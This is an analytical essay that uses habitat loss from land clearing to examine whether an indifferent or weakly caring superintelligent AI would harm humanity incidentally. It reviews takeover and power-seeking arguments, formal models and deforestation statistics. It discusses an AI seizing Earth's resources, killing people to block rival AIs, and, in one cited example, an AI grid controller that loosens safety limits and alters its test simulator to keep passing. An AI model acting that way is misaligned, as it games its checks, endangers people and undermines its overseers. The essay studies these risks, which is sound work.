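# Incidental harm to people from an indifferent AI, judged by the causes of habitat loss

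## Why indifference could be dangerous, and why habitat loss is the comparison

Ranchers clear tropical forest for pasture because grass grows badly under a closed canopy. They usually don't wish to harm the monkeys and frogs living there, but when the trees come down, most of the animals die or leave, and a species that lived only in that forest goes extinct. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think a very powerful AI could similarly destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with people.

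Writers on AI often mention animals in passing to show that harm doesn't require hatred, but we can learn more than that from habitat loss. Most people care somewhat about other species and would rather they survived, yet species keep dying out as farms expand. Land clearing is therefore a long and well-recorded case of a powerful party with a little concern for a weak one. The record includes successes as well as failures, and the difference between them may bear on how people would fare beside an AI far more capable than they are. The comparison is imperfect because people design AI, while animals had no part in designing humans.

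### The argument in steps

More matter and energy usually help an agent get more of whatever it wants. An AI that proves theorems needs computers and electricity, and so does an AI that runs a paperclip factory. This idea is called instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a leading statement of it in 2012, arguing that some intermediate aims make success more likely across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes and criticizes his statement.

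People need food, breathable air and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, and maintaining these takes sunlight, land and water that have other uses. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) made this the core of the section "Indifference, Not Malice" in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that a superintelligent AI could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and that human survival would become unlikely if the AI found uses for that energy that served its goals better than supporting human life.

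An indifferent optimizer is an agent that pursues a goal effectively and gives no weight to those its actions harm. It has no reason to keep the Earth habitable once doing so hinders that goal at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the best-known version of this idea in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, but "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

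Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in an online essay, *But why would the AI kill us?*, that an AI could take the Earth's atoms even though the universe holds plenty of others, because it can mine both the asteroids and the Earth. An indifferent AI would have reason to use living matter on Earth if that matter yielded more energy than it took to collect. The AI might also kill everyone without touching a human body, by building collectors around the sun and leaving the Earth to freeze.

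Soares also recalled, from an old and unchecked calculation, that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times the energy of one day's sunlight on the same area. If that is roughly right, a year of sunlight supplies more than thirty times the energy of burning what grows there. An AI seeking energy would therefore gain much more from the land than from using its inhabitants as material. A rancher likewise wants the land and has no use for the monkeys.

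One reason to prefer habitat loss to the line about atoms as a picture of the danger is that habitat loss illustrates incidental harm, which is a by-product of an action rather than its aim or a means to it. An AI that takes people apart for their atoms is using them, as a hunter uses a deer, while one that takes their sunlight harms them incidentally. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who disputed much of Soares's essay in the comments below it, thought a simpler scenario was even more likely, in which rapid industrial growth wrecks the climate and people die of the by-products.

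Soares gave another reason, unrelated to resources, that an AI might kill people. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the first might want to prevent the competition. Habitat loss is poor evidence about that danger because the killing would be deliberate, though without hatred, more like a farmer poisoning rats than clearing a wood.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), answering a list of propositions from Yudkowsky, accepted that an AI need not hate people to hurt them, but rejected the proposition that AI would gain capability very fast or open a huge lead over people. At the time, Caplan felt he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years. Without a large lead over people, an indifferent AI is a nuisance, because people can switch it off.

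Thorstad objects that even if a resource is useful to an agent, it does not follow that the agent would take it no matter how much that harmed everyone else. Money would help most people with most of their goals, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they also value fairness and the welfare of others. The argument needs the stronger claim that many agents would seek power or resources to a catastrophic degree, and Thorstad holds that its leading defenders have not established this.

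The bank example has little force against an agent that gives people zero weight, since it has no scruples about them to hold it back. Soares said explicitly that the essay covered only this case, and that a separate argument must show that an AI would not care at all. Much therefore depends on whether an AI would care about people a little or not at all.

### Malice, indifference and weak concern

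A malicious agent wants the harm itself. An indifferent agent gives no weight, positive or negative, to its victims. An agent with weak concern gives someone's survival or welfare a positive weight, but a small one compared with its other aims. Films about robot uprisings depend on malice, but serious writers on AI risk mostly set it aside. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) called the idea that hostile AI would appear spontaneously anthropomorphic and highly implausible, and argued that the risk comes from indifference.

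Weak concern is the hard case because motive alone doesn't determine the outcome. A malicious agent with enough power does the harm, and an indifferent one does it whenever there is something to gain. But a rancher who mildly likes having monkeys about may leave the forest standing on a steep bank where cattle would break their legs, and clear the same forest on good flat soil. The result depends on how much the rancher would lose by sparing the animals, whether the rancher knows they are there, and whether a neighbour will clear the bank anyway.

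Thorstad names two ways an AI's values could go badly wrong. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI counts the disempowerment of humanity as much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs the loss to people. Neither requires total indifference. A rancher could ruin a forest by caring too little about frogs or by caring enormously about beef, and the frogs would lose their habitat either way.

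A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, need not have either fault. Thorstad gives the example of an AI that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea, which is misaligned but poses little danger. He thinks nobody has yet made the case for expecting the drastic kinds of misalignment.

People are not totally indifferent to other species. They pay for national parks and pass laws against killing rare animals. This concern extends to gorillas, a favourite example in writing about AI. The host of the Peabody Museum's recorded lecture *Conserving the Great Apes in a Changing World* described an international programme to conserve the 800 or 900 mountain gorillas then living along the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Yet in the University of British Columbia's *A planet without apes?*, Jacqueline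 Sunderland-Groves, an ape expert at the university, explained that most of the range of Africa's great apes, which spans 21 countries, lies outside recognized protected areas. She expected the apes to lose huge areas of it as land use, climate and human numbers change.

### How the comparison developed

People discussing AI first used comparisons between species to talk about ability. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever have a human insight. Yudkowsky quoted the passage in the 2008 chapter and added the example of a wolf, which cannot understand how a gun works or what kind of power lets people invent guns. Yudkowsky thought such "species metaphors" were the nearest analogy for a much smarter AI, but admitted that they do not help anyone tell a detailed story. They show how badly the weaker side is outmatched,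 but not whether the stronger side would harm it.

In the debate about extraterrestrials, the geographer Jared Diamond warned astronomers that aliens might treat people as people have treated gorillas and chimpanzees, and listed killing, dissection and display in museums among the possibilities. Most of these harms would be deliberate. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) quoted the warning in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* and separated intentional from unintentional harm. They described an unintentional scenario in which aliens crush humanity by accident during an unrelated manoeuvre, and compared it to people destroying an ecosystem whose species then go extinct. They observed that people would generally prefer not to cause extinctions, "but we often prioritize other matters", and that in many cases nobody knew the endangered species was there until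 it had gone.

Those few lines describe weak concern, which can fail in two ways. Other aims can outrank it, or it can go unused because nobody noticed what was at stake. The scenario is a thought experiment to which Baum and colleagues assign no probability, but it is useful here for the mechanism it describes.

Eden's examples from 2016 are looser. People farm pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, they hunted the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it, and they destroy anthills when they build motorways. Only the anthill is a clear case of incidental harm, because the farmer and the hunter harmed the animals to get their bodies. Eden also suggested that a wider gap in intelligence may bring greater indifference. The examples don't establish that, since humans hunted the sea mink to extinction but now pay to protect mountain gorillas.

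The gorilla has since become the standard animal for this comparison. Envisioning's glossary entry on the "gorilla problem" credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with popularizing the analogy, in which gorillas have almost no say over their fate in a world shaped by human decisions. A speaker in a short Big Think recording said that people never conspired against gorillas but "just don't care about them enough", which implies that people do care a little.

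Ants also appear in arguments that an indifferent AI would leave people safe. A reader commenting on Caplan's post quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expected very smart AIs to be interested mainly in one another, as people are. Schmidhuber pointed out that people are far smarter than ants but kill only the few that invade their homes, and that all the ants together still weigh about as much as all the people. This argument has a gap, because humanity is a single species, so far living on a single planet, while ants are a large and varied group spread over most of the land. Ants as a group can thrive even when a road or a plantation wipes out one species with a small range.

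Soares's essay gave the example of horses, whose numbers fell steeply once cars replaced them. Those that remain do so largely because some people enjoy having them around. Usefulness protected horses at first, and affection did later. People might be useful to an AI for a while, as horses were to farmers, but Soares expected a sufficiently capable AI to find better partners or build them. Wild animals in a forest that someone wants for pasture were mostly never protected by usefulness, so they are a better guide than horses to how much concern alone can do.

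### The terms, on one ranch

Habitat loss is a change to a place that leaves it unable to support the species that lived there. It can happen without anyone shooting or trapping an animal. One cause is commodity-driven land conversion, the permanent clearing of natural land to produce goods such as beef, palm oil, soy or minerals. A forest may grow back after a fire or after a family has farmed a plot for a few seasons, but a working ranch keeps it from returning. Commodity-driven conversion resembles the AI argument more than the other causes do, because somebody wants lasting use of the place for a purpose unrelated to the species there.

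Opportunity cost is what an agent gives up by protecting something instead of using the resource. If the forest would earn $20,000 a year as pasture, the rancher gives up that income by leaving it alone. In the list that Caplan answered, Yudkowsky applied the term to an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. By leaving a person alive, it would give up the paperclips it could have made from that person's atoms. How much a real AI would give up by sparing humanity is disputed, and Christiano puts it at a minute fraction of what the AI could command.

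Suppose a government turns the forest into a park, and ten years later the trees are still there. The park may have saved them, or the land may have been so steep and remote that no rancher would have cleared it anyway. To find out, researchers need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the park, which they usually build from similar land that stayed unprotected. They also need to check whether the rancher cleared the next valley instead. Conservationists call this leakage, when a protective measure moves harm elsewhere without preventing it.

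The park is an example of separation, which protects the weaker party by keeping the stronger party's activity away from it. Coexistence limits the harm when both share a place, as when a rancher keeps some of the trees and guards the herd with dogs instead of shooting the jaguars. Both approaches could also apply to people. Baum and colleagues discuss the "zoo hypothesis", an old proposal that extraterrestrials treat the Earth as a wildlife preserve and stay out of it, and they call avoiding contact the most straightforward protection against an alien disease. With AI, separation might mean leaving the Earth to people and putting heavy industry in space, while coexistence might mean allowing factories and data centres on Earth under strict limits on the heat they release and the land and water they use.

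The record of habitat loss can therefore help with two questions about people and AI. When is a weak concern for others enough to protect them? And if a stronger party wants to spare a weaker one, does it protect the weaker one better by staying away or by doing less harm in a place they share?

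## Formal models of when a small weight on protection changes the outcome

An agent that cares a billion times more about its main goal than about someone's survival might use a billionth of its resources to protect them, none at all, or whatever their survival requires. A few lines of algebra show how each result can follow from a small weight, depending on how the agent values having more of something.

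### Three ways to value protection

The agent has total resources R. It spends x on protection and the rest, R − x, on its main goal. Protection has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the main goal has weight 1 − w.

If the agent's values are linear, each extra unit of something is worth as much to it as the last. Suppose it has R units of resources, spends x of them on protection and the rest on its main goal, and gives protection a weight of w. Each unit of resources produces an amount a of what the agent wants if spent on the main goal, or an amount b of protection. The agent maximizes (1 − w)a(R − x) + wbx. Moving one unit of resources to protection gains wb and loses (1 − w)a, however much the agent has already moved. It therefore spends nothing on protection if wb is less than (1 − w)a, and everything if wb is greater. If w is one billionth, protection would have to produce about a billion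 times as much per unit of resources as the main goal before the agent spent anything on it.

With logarithmic values, every doubling of spending on a use adds the same value, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The agent now maximizes (1 − w) ln(R − x) + w ln(x). At the best x, the last unit is worth the same in both uses, so (1 − w)/(R − x) = w/x, which gives x = wR. With a weight of one billionth on protection, an agent with a trillion dollars spends a thousand dollars on it.

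This result depends on a strong assumption. The logarithm of x falls without limit as x approaches zero, so complete neglect counts as infinitely bad, however small w is. We can drop that assumption by replacing ln(x) with ln(x + k), where k is the protection the weaker party already has without the agent's help, for example because nobody has built a road to its forest yet. The best x is then wR − (1 − w)k, or zero if that is negative. With w at one billionth, the agent devotes nothing to protection until its resources reach about a billion times k.

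Keeping people alive often takes some minimum amount of resources, c. Spending less than c then saves nobody and spending more adds nothing, so the agent spends either c or zero. It spends c only if it values their survival more than the other uses of c. Whether having more resources makes it more willing to do so depends on how it values its main goal. If that value is linear in resources, giving up c loses the same amount of value however much the agent has. If it is logarithmic, the loss is roughly proportional to c/R, where R is the agent's total resources, so an agent with a thousand times the resources loses about a thousandth as much value.

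"The AI would care a little" is an incomplete premise, because the same small w can lead to spending a thousand dollars on protection or nothing. The result depends on which kind of values a rancher or an AI has, and we can't determine that from the algebra.

### Peaches and apples

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and a commenter argued over this gap under Greenblatt's online essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Greenblatt held that an extremely small motivation to keep people alive could be enough to stop industrial growth from killing most of them, because sparing them would use only a tiny share of the resources an AI would eventually control. The commenter thought it was a fallacy to assume that an AI with "slight caring" would give up a slight percentage of its resources. Even if saving the Earth required only a billionth of the galaxies within reach, that could still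 be an entire galaxy, and an AI might have other uses for it.

The commenter compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. This shopper buys peaches every time, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Even someone who likes a little variety might stop at five favourite fruits and never buy apples, if apples ranked tenth.

Greenblatt replied that the argument assumed no taste for variety. Greenblatt used "slight caring" to mean caring enough to allocate between a billionth and a trillionth of one's resources, whereas the shopper's attitude to apples was only a slight preference. An agent that cares in Greenblatt's sense still allocates the same share after discovering that it has far more resources than it thought. An agent with a slight preference gives up at most a fixed amount of value, which becomes a smaller share of its resources as they grow.

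By Greenblatt's definition, the agent is willing to allocate a billionth of its resources to protecting people, so it will. The definition does not establish whether a small motivation left over from training would take that form. Greenblatt found that form fairly natural. The commenter thought it described some human behaviour well but was a bad fit for agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). A later comment described an AI that chooses the best use of each block of resources in turn. It considers people each time, but another use always scores higher.

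The commenter also thought that long plans would weaken a slight concern further. An AI that chooses partly at random, favoring the options it prefers, might choose to save the Earth one time in a hundred. If saving the Earth took three such choices, each independent, the chance would fall to one in a million.

The fruit example assumes that a peach and an apple take up the same space in the pantry. If a corner of the shelf is too small for a peach, even a shopper with strictly linear tastes may as well put an apple there. Similarly, a rancher gives up little by protecting a steep bank where cattle would break their legs. An agent with linear values protects nothing only if it would give up about the same amount by protecting any piece of land, and on real land that amount varies.

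### A hundred parcels of forest

Suppose a forest consists of 100 parcels. Clearing the least valuable parcel would earn $1,000, the next $2,000, and so on up to $100,000 for the most valuable. A species living there can survive on any 20 parcels, but no fewer, and its survival is worth $300,000 to whoever decides which parcels to clear.

A single decider keeps the 20 parcels with the lowest returns and clears the other 80. The returns forgone add up to 210, less than the 300 that survival is worth, so the species survives and the decider has a net gain of 90. If survival were worth only 200, the decider would clear all 100 parcels, because keeping 20 would forgo more than survival is worth and keeping 19 would not save the species. Changing the value placed on survival therefore affects the outcome only if it crosses 210, so a small change near that threshold can matter more than a large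 change elsewhere.

In the next case, each parcel has a separate owner. The species needs 20 parcels, and each owner values keeping one forested at a twentieth of the value of survival, or 15. Owners keep their forest if the land would otherwise earn 15 or less, assuming that an owner who is indifferent keeps it. That leaves 15 parcels of forest, five fewer than the species needs. These owners give up 120 in income, and the species still dies out.

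Better information would not help these owners. Any group of 20 parcels includes at least one that would earn 20 or more if cleared, and its owner would rather clear it than accept a benefit of 15. An owner who expects this has no reason to keep even the poorest parcel.

The owners care enough between them to save the species, but they need a way to act together. A payment between neighbours would solve the problem. The owners of parcels 16 to 20 would each need between 1 and 5 more, or 15 in total, to make keeping the forest worthwhile. The owners of the 15 cheapest parcels together gain 105 more from the species' survival than they lose by not clearing, so they could easily afford this.

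The example assumes that any 20 parcels will do. If the species can live only on the 20 most valuable, keeping them costs 1,810, and a concern worth 300 is too small to protect them even with a single decider. Governments also tend to put parks on cheap land, which matters a great deal if the animals live elsewhere. The example also treats scattered parcels as one habitat, although a species may need them to be connected.

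For AI, the example suggests asking how many agents make the decision as well as how much each one cares. It can't show how many powerful AIs there would be or whether they could reach an agreement, and it assumes somebody knows the species needs 20 parcels.

### Fixed costs, impatience and competition

Greenblatt lists several ways an AI's small motivation to keep people alive might fail even though keeping them alive would take few resources. These concern the effort of acting at all, time, and rivals.

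Before protecting a species, somebody has to find out where it lives, decide what to do and check that it works. Suppose this work costs 100 in the forest example, however many parcels the decider keeps. Saving the species now costs 310 and is worth 300, so the decider clears everything. Fixed costs are especially likely to prevent protection when concern is weak, because weak concern justifies only a small outlay. A household with $50,000 a year and a weight of one ten-thousandth on frogs would give $5, but it probably values the hour it would spend choosing a frog charity at more than that.

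Greenblatt thinks human organizations almost never do a good job of fulfilling very small, cheap priorities that differ from their other work. He thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better placed to do so, and it seems unlikely, though possible, that an AI would care slightly about people but never get around to saving them. One reason for some optimism is that agents can spread a fixed cost across several species. If the same survey serves ten species with separate habitats, each species' share of the survey's cost is 10 instead of the full 100, and saving each one costs 220 in total.

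The more impatient an AI is, the more it loses by delaying. Suppose it could spare people by postponing its expansion by a month. If it values next year's results 5% less than this year's, it would lose about 0.4% of everything it hopes to achieve. That is about four million times the loss that a one-billionth weight on protecting people would justify. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less interested in taking over and more willing to make deals with people.

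Impatience can also shrink the benefit of protection. In the forest example, suppose the income from clearing comes at once but the value of the species' survival comes ten years later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 300 in ten years is worth about 223 today, and the decider still keeps the 20 parcels. At 5% it is worth about 184, and the decider clears them.

A small reward can determine what an agent does if it comes often enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that maximizes its average reward over time and whose designer has mistakenly put a small reward on a means to its goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in a state that brings none. For example, a goal that brings 100 points once every 10,000 steps averages 0.01 points a step. If the means brings 0.05 points at every step, its average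 is higher, so the agent stays there and never pursues the goal. A weak concern might win in the same way if it were rewarded continually and the rival aim only rarely. Concern for the monkeys has no such advantage over ranching, because pasture earns money every year.

Competition can remove the agents who pay for protection. Suppose the 100 forest owners are replaced by tenants who care about the species just as much but must pay rent equal to what their parcel would earn if cleared. A tenant who keeps the trees can't pay the rent and loses the parcel to someone who will clear it, so the number of protected parcels falls from 15 to zero.

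Slower growth has a similar effect over time. Suppose two groups of companies begin with equal wealth, and one grows by 10% a year while the other spends some of its profit on protection and grows by 9%. The companies that pay for protection hold 29% of total wealth after 100 years and about 1% after 500. A smaller cost makes this decline slower. If protection reduced the 10% growth rate by only a billionth of its value, the companies that pay would take more than seven billion years to fall from half of the total to a third.

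Greenblatt therefore treats competition as a danger when AIs can't coordinate and sparing people would take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. An AI that controls a thousandth of the economy but provides everything needed to spare humanity gives up a far larger share of its resources than one that controls the whole economy. A winner-take-all race is worse still, because even a short delay could lose an AI everything. A rule that binds all the competitors would remove the disadvantage of sparing people, just as a ban on clearing the 20 cheapest parcels would stop landlords from charging their tenants rent for clearing them.

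### Taking resources from a place the agent barely values

In the forest examples, the decider already owns the land, but *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that can collect resources from wherever they are. The agent's universe is divided into regions, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state. If it values every possible state of the region where people live equally, it is indifferent to that region, and whatever it does there serves its aims elsewhere.

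They proved that such an agent will take resources from the people's region if doing so yields at least as many resources as it uses and allows a better result elsewhere than the agent could otherwise get. They then extended the theorem to an agent that cares slightly about what happens in that region. Let D be the difference in value, to the agent, between the best and the worst that could happen there. If the region's resources would improve the result elsewhere by more than D, every optimal plan involves taking some of them.

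The theorem is weaker than it may seem, because it counts any action that yields something new as taking resources. An agent that puts solar panels on an empty desert satisfies it as well as one that strips the planet. The model also lets regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources, so it omits much of the incidental harm that industry does, such as smoke or heat spreading from one region to another.

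Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated the model with a toy universe of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to flip another bit from 0 to 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but values them more in some regions than in others. If it gives the people's region no weight and has enough 0s to flip elsewhere, it burns all the bits in the people's region, or all but one. If it gives the region a small weight, it will still burn a 1 there to create a 1 in a region it values more, unless it can find a useless 0 to burn instead. A small weight affects which bits the agent burns first, but protects the region only while the agent has bits it values less to burn.

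With a larger weight, this agent would turn as many of the region's bits as it could into 1s, whether or not the inhabitants wanted this, rather than leave the region alone. Similarly, a landowner who wants a lawn may be no better for a meadow's butterflies than one who wants a car park.

The model supports Soares's point that plentiful resources in space would not protect the Earth. Anyone arguing that an AI would leave the Earth alone has to show that the AI would lose more than it gained by taking the Earth's resources. This holds for an agent that always wants more and can act in many places at once. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is practically omniscient and stands outside its universe, and that the model doesn't show what an agent with limited abilities would find. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to such theorems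 and uses this model as one of its two main examples.

### Goals that leave something out

A designer can accidentally create an indifferent optimizer by giving an AI a goal that leaves out some of what people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several features of the world and a robot whose goal covers only some of them. The person wants more of every feature, but resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another.

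They first proved that if the robot's efforts settle into a final state, every feature omitted from its goal ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above that value, the robot could give up a little of it for more of something in its goal, so it would not yet have settled.

That need not be terrible, because the lowest possible value might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which it becomes terrible. The first is that, for any level of well-being, however low, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either impossible or worse than that level. If an omitted feature can also sink low enough, a robot pursuing any incomplete goal will eventually bring the person below that level. Diminishing returns help create these conditions, since trading one feature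 for another may be worthwhile at first and ruinous later.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their total utility is the sum of these four, whose squares can add up to no more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

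The size of the harm depends heavily on how low a feature can sink. The best possible outcome in this example is 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. If no feature can go below zero, a system that counts only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14. The designers lose almost a third of the possible value, which is bad but hardly a catastrophe. The theorem yields unlimited harm only where features can fall without limit, or at least very far. Human survival may be such a feature, since people put an enormous value on not dying, but this has to be assumed because the theorem does not prove it.

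An omitted feature has zero weight, so the theorems describe indifference. In the same example, a system with weak concern might give full weight to three features and a hundredth of that weight to well-being. It would end with about 5.8 units of each of the three and 0.06 of well-being. Well-being gets a small share instead of nothing, even though the system's values are linear, because each extra unit of a feature uses up more of the limit than the last. But if the community needs 1 unit of well-being to hold together, it still falls apart.

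Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied two remedies. The first is for the robot to keep every omitted feature exactly as it was. If it can, any progress toward its goal benefits the person. This resembles fencing off a forest and farming everywhere else, and it requires the robot to avoid affecting a large set of things that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep revising the goal. This works if the robot never wastes resources or interferes with the revisions, the person always picks the features that matter most at the time, and the world changes slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

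Unlike the monkeys, which can't change a rancher's goals, people can change an AI's goals, at least while it lets them. This advantage matters most before the AI becomes powerful.

### Measuring catastrophe, and how much a designer must specify

An AI can fall short of the best possible result without causing a disaster. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose to measure the difference with two reference points. The baseline is how good things would be if nobody deployed the AI. The "orthogonal value" is how good things would be if events had no connection to what people want, as in a world arranged at random. One can express the damage as how far the AI has moved things from the baseline toward the orthogonal value, as a share of the whole distance. A robot that breaks a vase has covered almost none of that distance.

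They chose not to measure against the worst possible world, because only a malicious agent would aim for that. Their example is clearing a rainforest, which is catastrophic for the animals but arguably much better for them than deliberate torture. The definition fits incidental harm well, but it doesn't indicate how likely such harm is.

In an earlier paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the same three researchers worked out how much information about people's preferences a safe goal must contain. They considered goals that score outcomes and ignore how the AI brought them about. In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the AI will be able to reach. The designer therefore has to identify a great many safe outcomes so that at least one will be reachable.

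Suppose that one outcome in a thousand is safe, that the AI can reach one outcome in a billion, and that the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. Marklund and colleagues' formula then requires about four billion bits of information, or half a gigabyte, which is much less than the data companies use to train a large language model. They expect real cases to need vastly more, because describing a single outcome for an AI that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and the list might include millions or billions of outcomes.

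The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People do generalize, so someone who understands why flooding one village is bad doesn't need to be taught separately about the next. The three researchers also analysed a version in which the AI generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups, and they argue that the amount of information needed would probably still be prohibitive. They leave other kinds of generalization to future work. Their theorem also covers only goals that the designer fixes in advance, and they suggest continually updating the goals as a possible remedy.

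In this model, incompetent agents are fairly safe. A humanoid robot with an untrained brain just falls over, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world. In a more ordinary example from Marklund and colleagues, an AI runs an electricity grid with the goal of having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. These changes make a huge blackout much more likely, though nobody wanted one.

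They also proved that, under mild conditions, some imperfect goal combined with some limit on how hard the AI optimizes does better than using no AI. Similarly, frogs are much safer near a farmer with an axe than near one with a fleet of bulldozers, even though both farmers may care equally little about them. The proof establishes that a useful limit exists but does not identify it.

### What a model of extinction would need

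None of these models represents the real world in enough detail to show that an AI would kill everyone. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would need before it could test the argument for extinction. They begin with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal to the extreme will cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, and it concerns only unlimited optimization, which may never be achievable.

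The argument they examine adds two claims to the familiar one that an AI would take apart people's surroundings for resources. The first is that human values are hard to state precisely, so the AI's goal will be at least slightly wrong. The second is that restrictions on a sufficiently powerful AI will fail, because it can act through people, build helpers, break the barriers or do something its designers never thought of.

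Kovarik and colleagues compare modelling extinction from AI to checking whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model with a motionless Moon can't help, however precise it is. A useful model of extinction from AI must include whatever the argument relies on. It can't treat "human" and "harm" as predefined labels, because the argument depends on how hard such things are to define. The AI must be able to dismantle almost anything, and human extinction must be a possible outcome. The model must also contain at least one of the ways around restrictions, such as other agents who respond flexibly to what the AI does, or barriers that are part of the world and so can be broken.

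Whatever the argument, somebody must also have built or chosen the model with some care for accuracy. For a rigorous proof, experts must also be able to find nearly optimal strategies in the model and prove that they are nearly optimal, which is possible for some versions of poker but not for the real world.

The model of a hundred forest parcels is easy to solve because it fails most of the other conditions. Extinction is possible there, but a species is represented only by a threshold of 20 parcels, and a decider can only clear or keep each parcel. The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also acts on predefined features. Each condition makes a model more realistic but harder to solve, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all of them may be impossible to analyze rigorously. Testing the hypothesis directly by experiment could require building the dangerous AI. They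 conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to determine whether AI could cause extinction.

They concede that researchers could split the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model. The forest example answers one of these by proving that a group of owners can lose a species that they would all rather keep and could together afford to save. Researchers would have to observe real land to find out how often this happens.

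## Satellite, trade and species records on why habitats and species are lost

Satellite images can show that trees have gone, but not why. A later image may show grass, but the land could be a working ranch, an abandoned field, or a plot held by a speculator waiting for a new road. To estimate how much forest people clear for beef or palm oil, researchers combine satellite images with crop maps and government farm statistics. Their totals differ, partly because they count different things.

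### Tracing cleared land to a product

*Global patterns of commodity-driven deforestation and associated carbon emissions* (Singh and Persson, 2026) traces clearing from 2001 to 2022 to 184 farm and forest products in 179 countries. Its model, DeDuCE, starts with satellite data that divide the land into 30-metre squares and give the year each square first lost its trees. The model excludes squares where trees covered less than a quarter of the ground in 2000. It also excludes existing timber plantations, so felling a planted crop of pines doesn't count as deforestation.

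They then overlaid land-use maps on the remaining squares, using the most specific map available for each. A map of soy fields took priority over a map of cropland in general, which took priority over a coarse map of the main causes of forest loss. They checked for farms before fires, so they counted forest that a rancher burned to make pasture as pasture and excluded forest that burned in a wildfire.

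Where maps can't identify the crop, Singh and Persson used farm statistics, which show how much a country's pasture, cropland and harvested area of each crop grew. Suppose a country loses 1,000 hectares of natural forest (a hectare is the area of a square 100 metres on each side). Maps show soy on 300 hectares, pasture on 400 and an unknown crop on 200, and a wildfire destroyed the other 100. If the harvested area of maize grew three times as much as that of cassava, and no other unmapped crop expanded, the model assigns 150 of the 200 hectares to maize and 50 to cassava. Nobody has seen maize growing on those 150 hectares, so the number is an estimate of the likely cause, based on what happened in the country as a whole.

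The world lost 471 million hectares of tree cover over those 22 years, an area somewhat larger than the European Union. Crops, pasture and timber plantations replaced natural forest on about 122 million of those hectares, or 26%. The share was 42% in tropical countries but 9% elsewhere, where wildfires and timber harvests cause most of the loss.

Pasture, mostly for beef, accounted for about 42% of the 122 million hectares. Oilseeds and oily fruits, chiefly oil palm and soy, accounted for 16%, and timber plantations for 14%. Maize, rice and cassava together accounted for about 11%. That is more than cocoa, coffee and rubber combined, although the European Union's new deforestation law covers those three crops and not the staples.

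Singh and Persson count everything farmers grow as a commodity, including food they grow for their own families. A family that clears forest for cassava to avoid going hungry has a much stronger reason to do so than a company choosing between two investments. The family's behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a rich and powerful agent would treat something it cared about slightly. The beef and palm oil businesses are better evidence, and they account for a large part of the total.

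The figures for particular crops are much less certain than the ranking of the largest causes. Maps of specific crops support only 12–15% of the deforestation that Singh and Persson attributed to particular causes. Broader maps, mostly of pasture and plantations, support another 30–35%, and more than half depends partly on statistics. When they ran their model with only the forest-loss data and farm statistics, the global total rose by 86%, and the deforestation assigned to Brazilian soy more than doubled.

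### Clearing that produces nothing

Some of the land that people clear for farming never becomes a farm. *Disentangling the numbers behind agriculture-driven tropical deforestation* (Pendrill, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) compared the available estimates for the tropics in 2011–2015 and found that 90–99% of deforestation happened in landscapes where agriculture was the main cause of forest loss, but only 45–65% of the deforested land became productive farmland within a few years.

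Singh and Persson used better maps and found crops or cattle on much of the land that older statistics had missed. They still could not connect about a fifth of agriculture-driven deforestation in tropical countries (25 million of 130 million hectares) to any product. The true share may be higher, because they counted all new pasture as productive, even where it held hardly any cattle.

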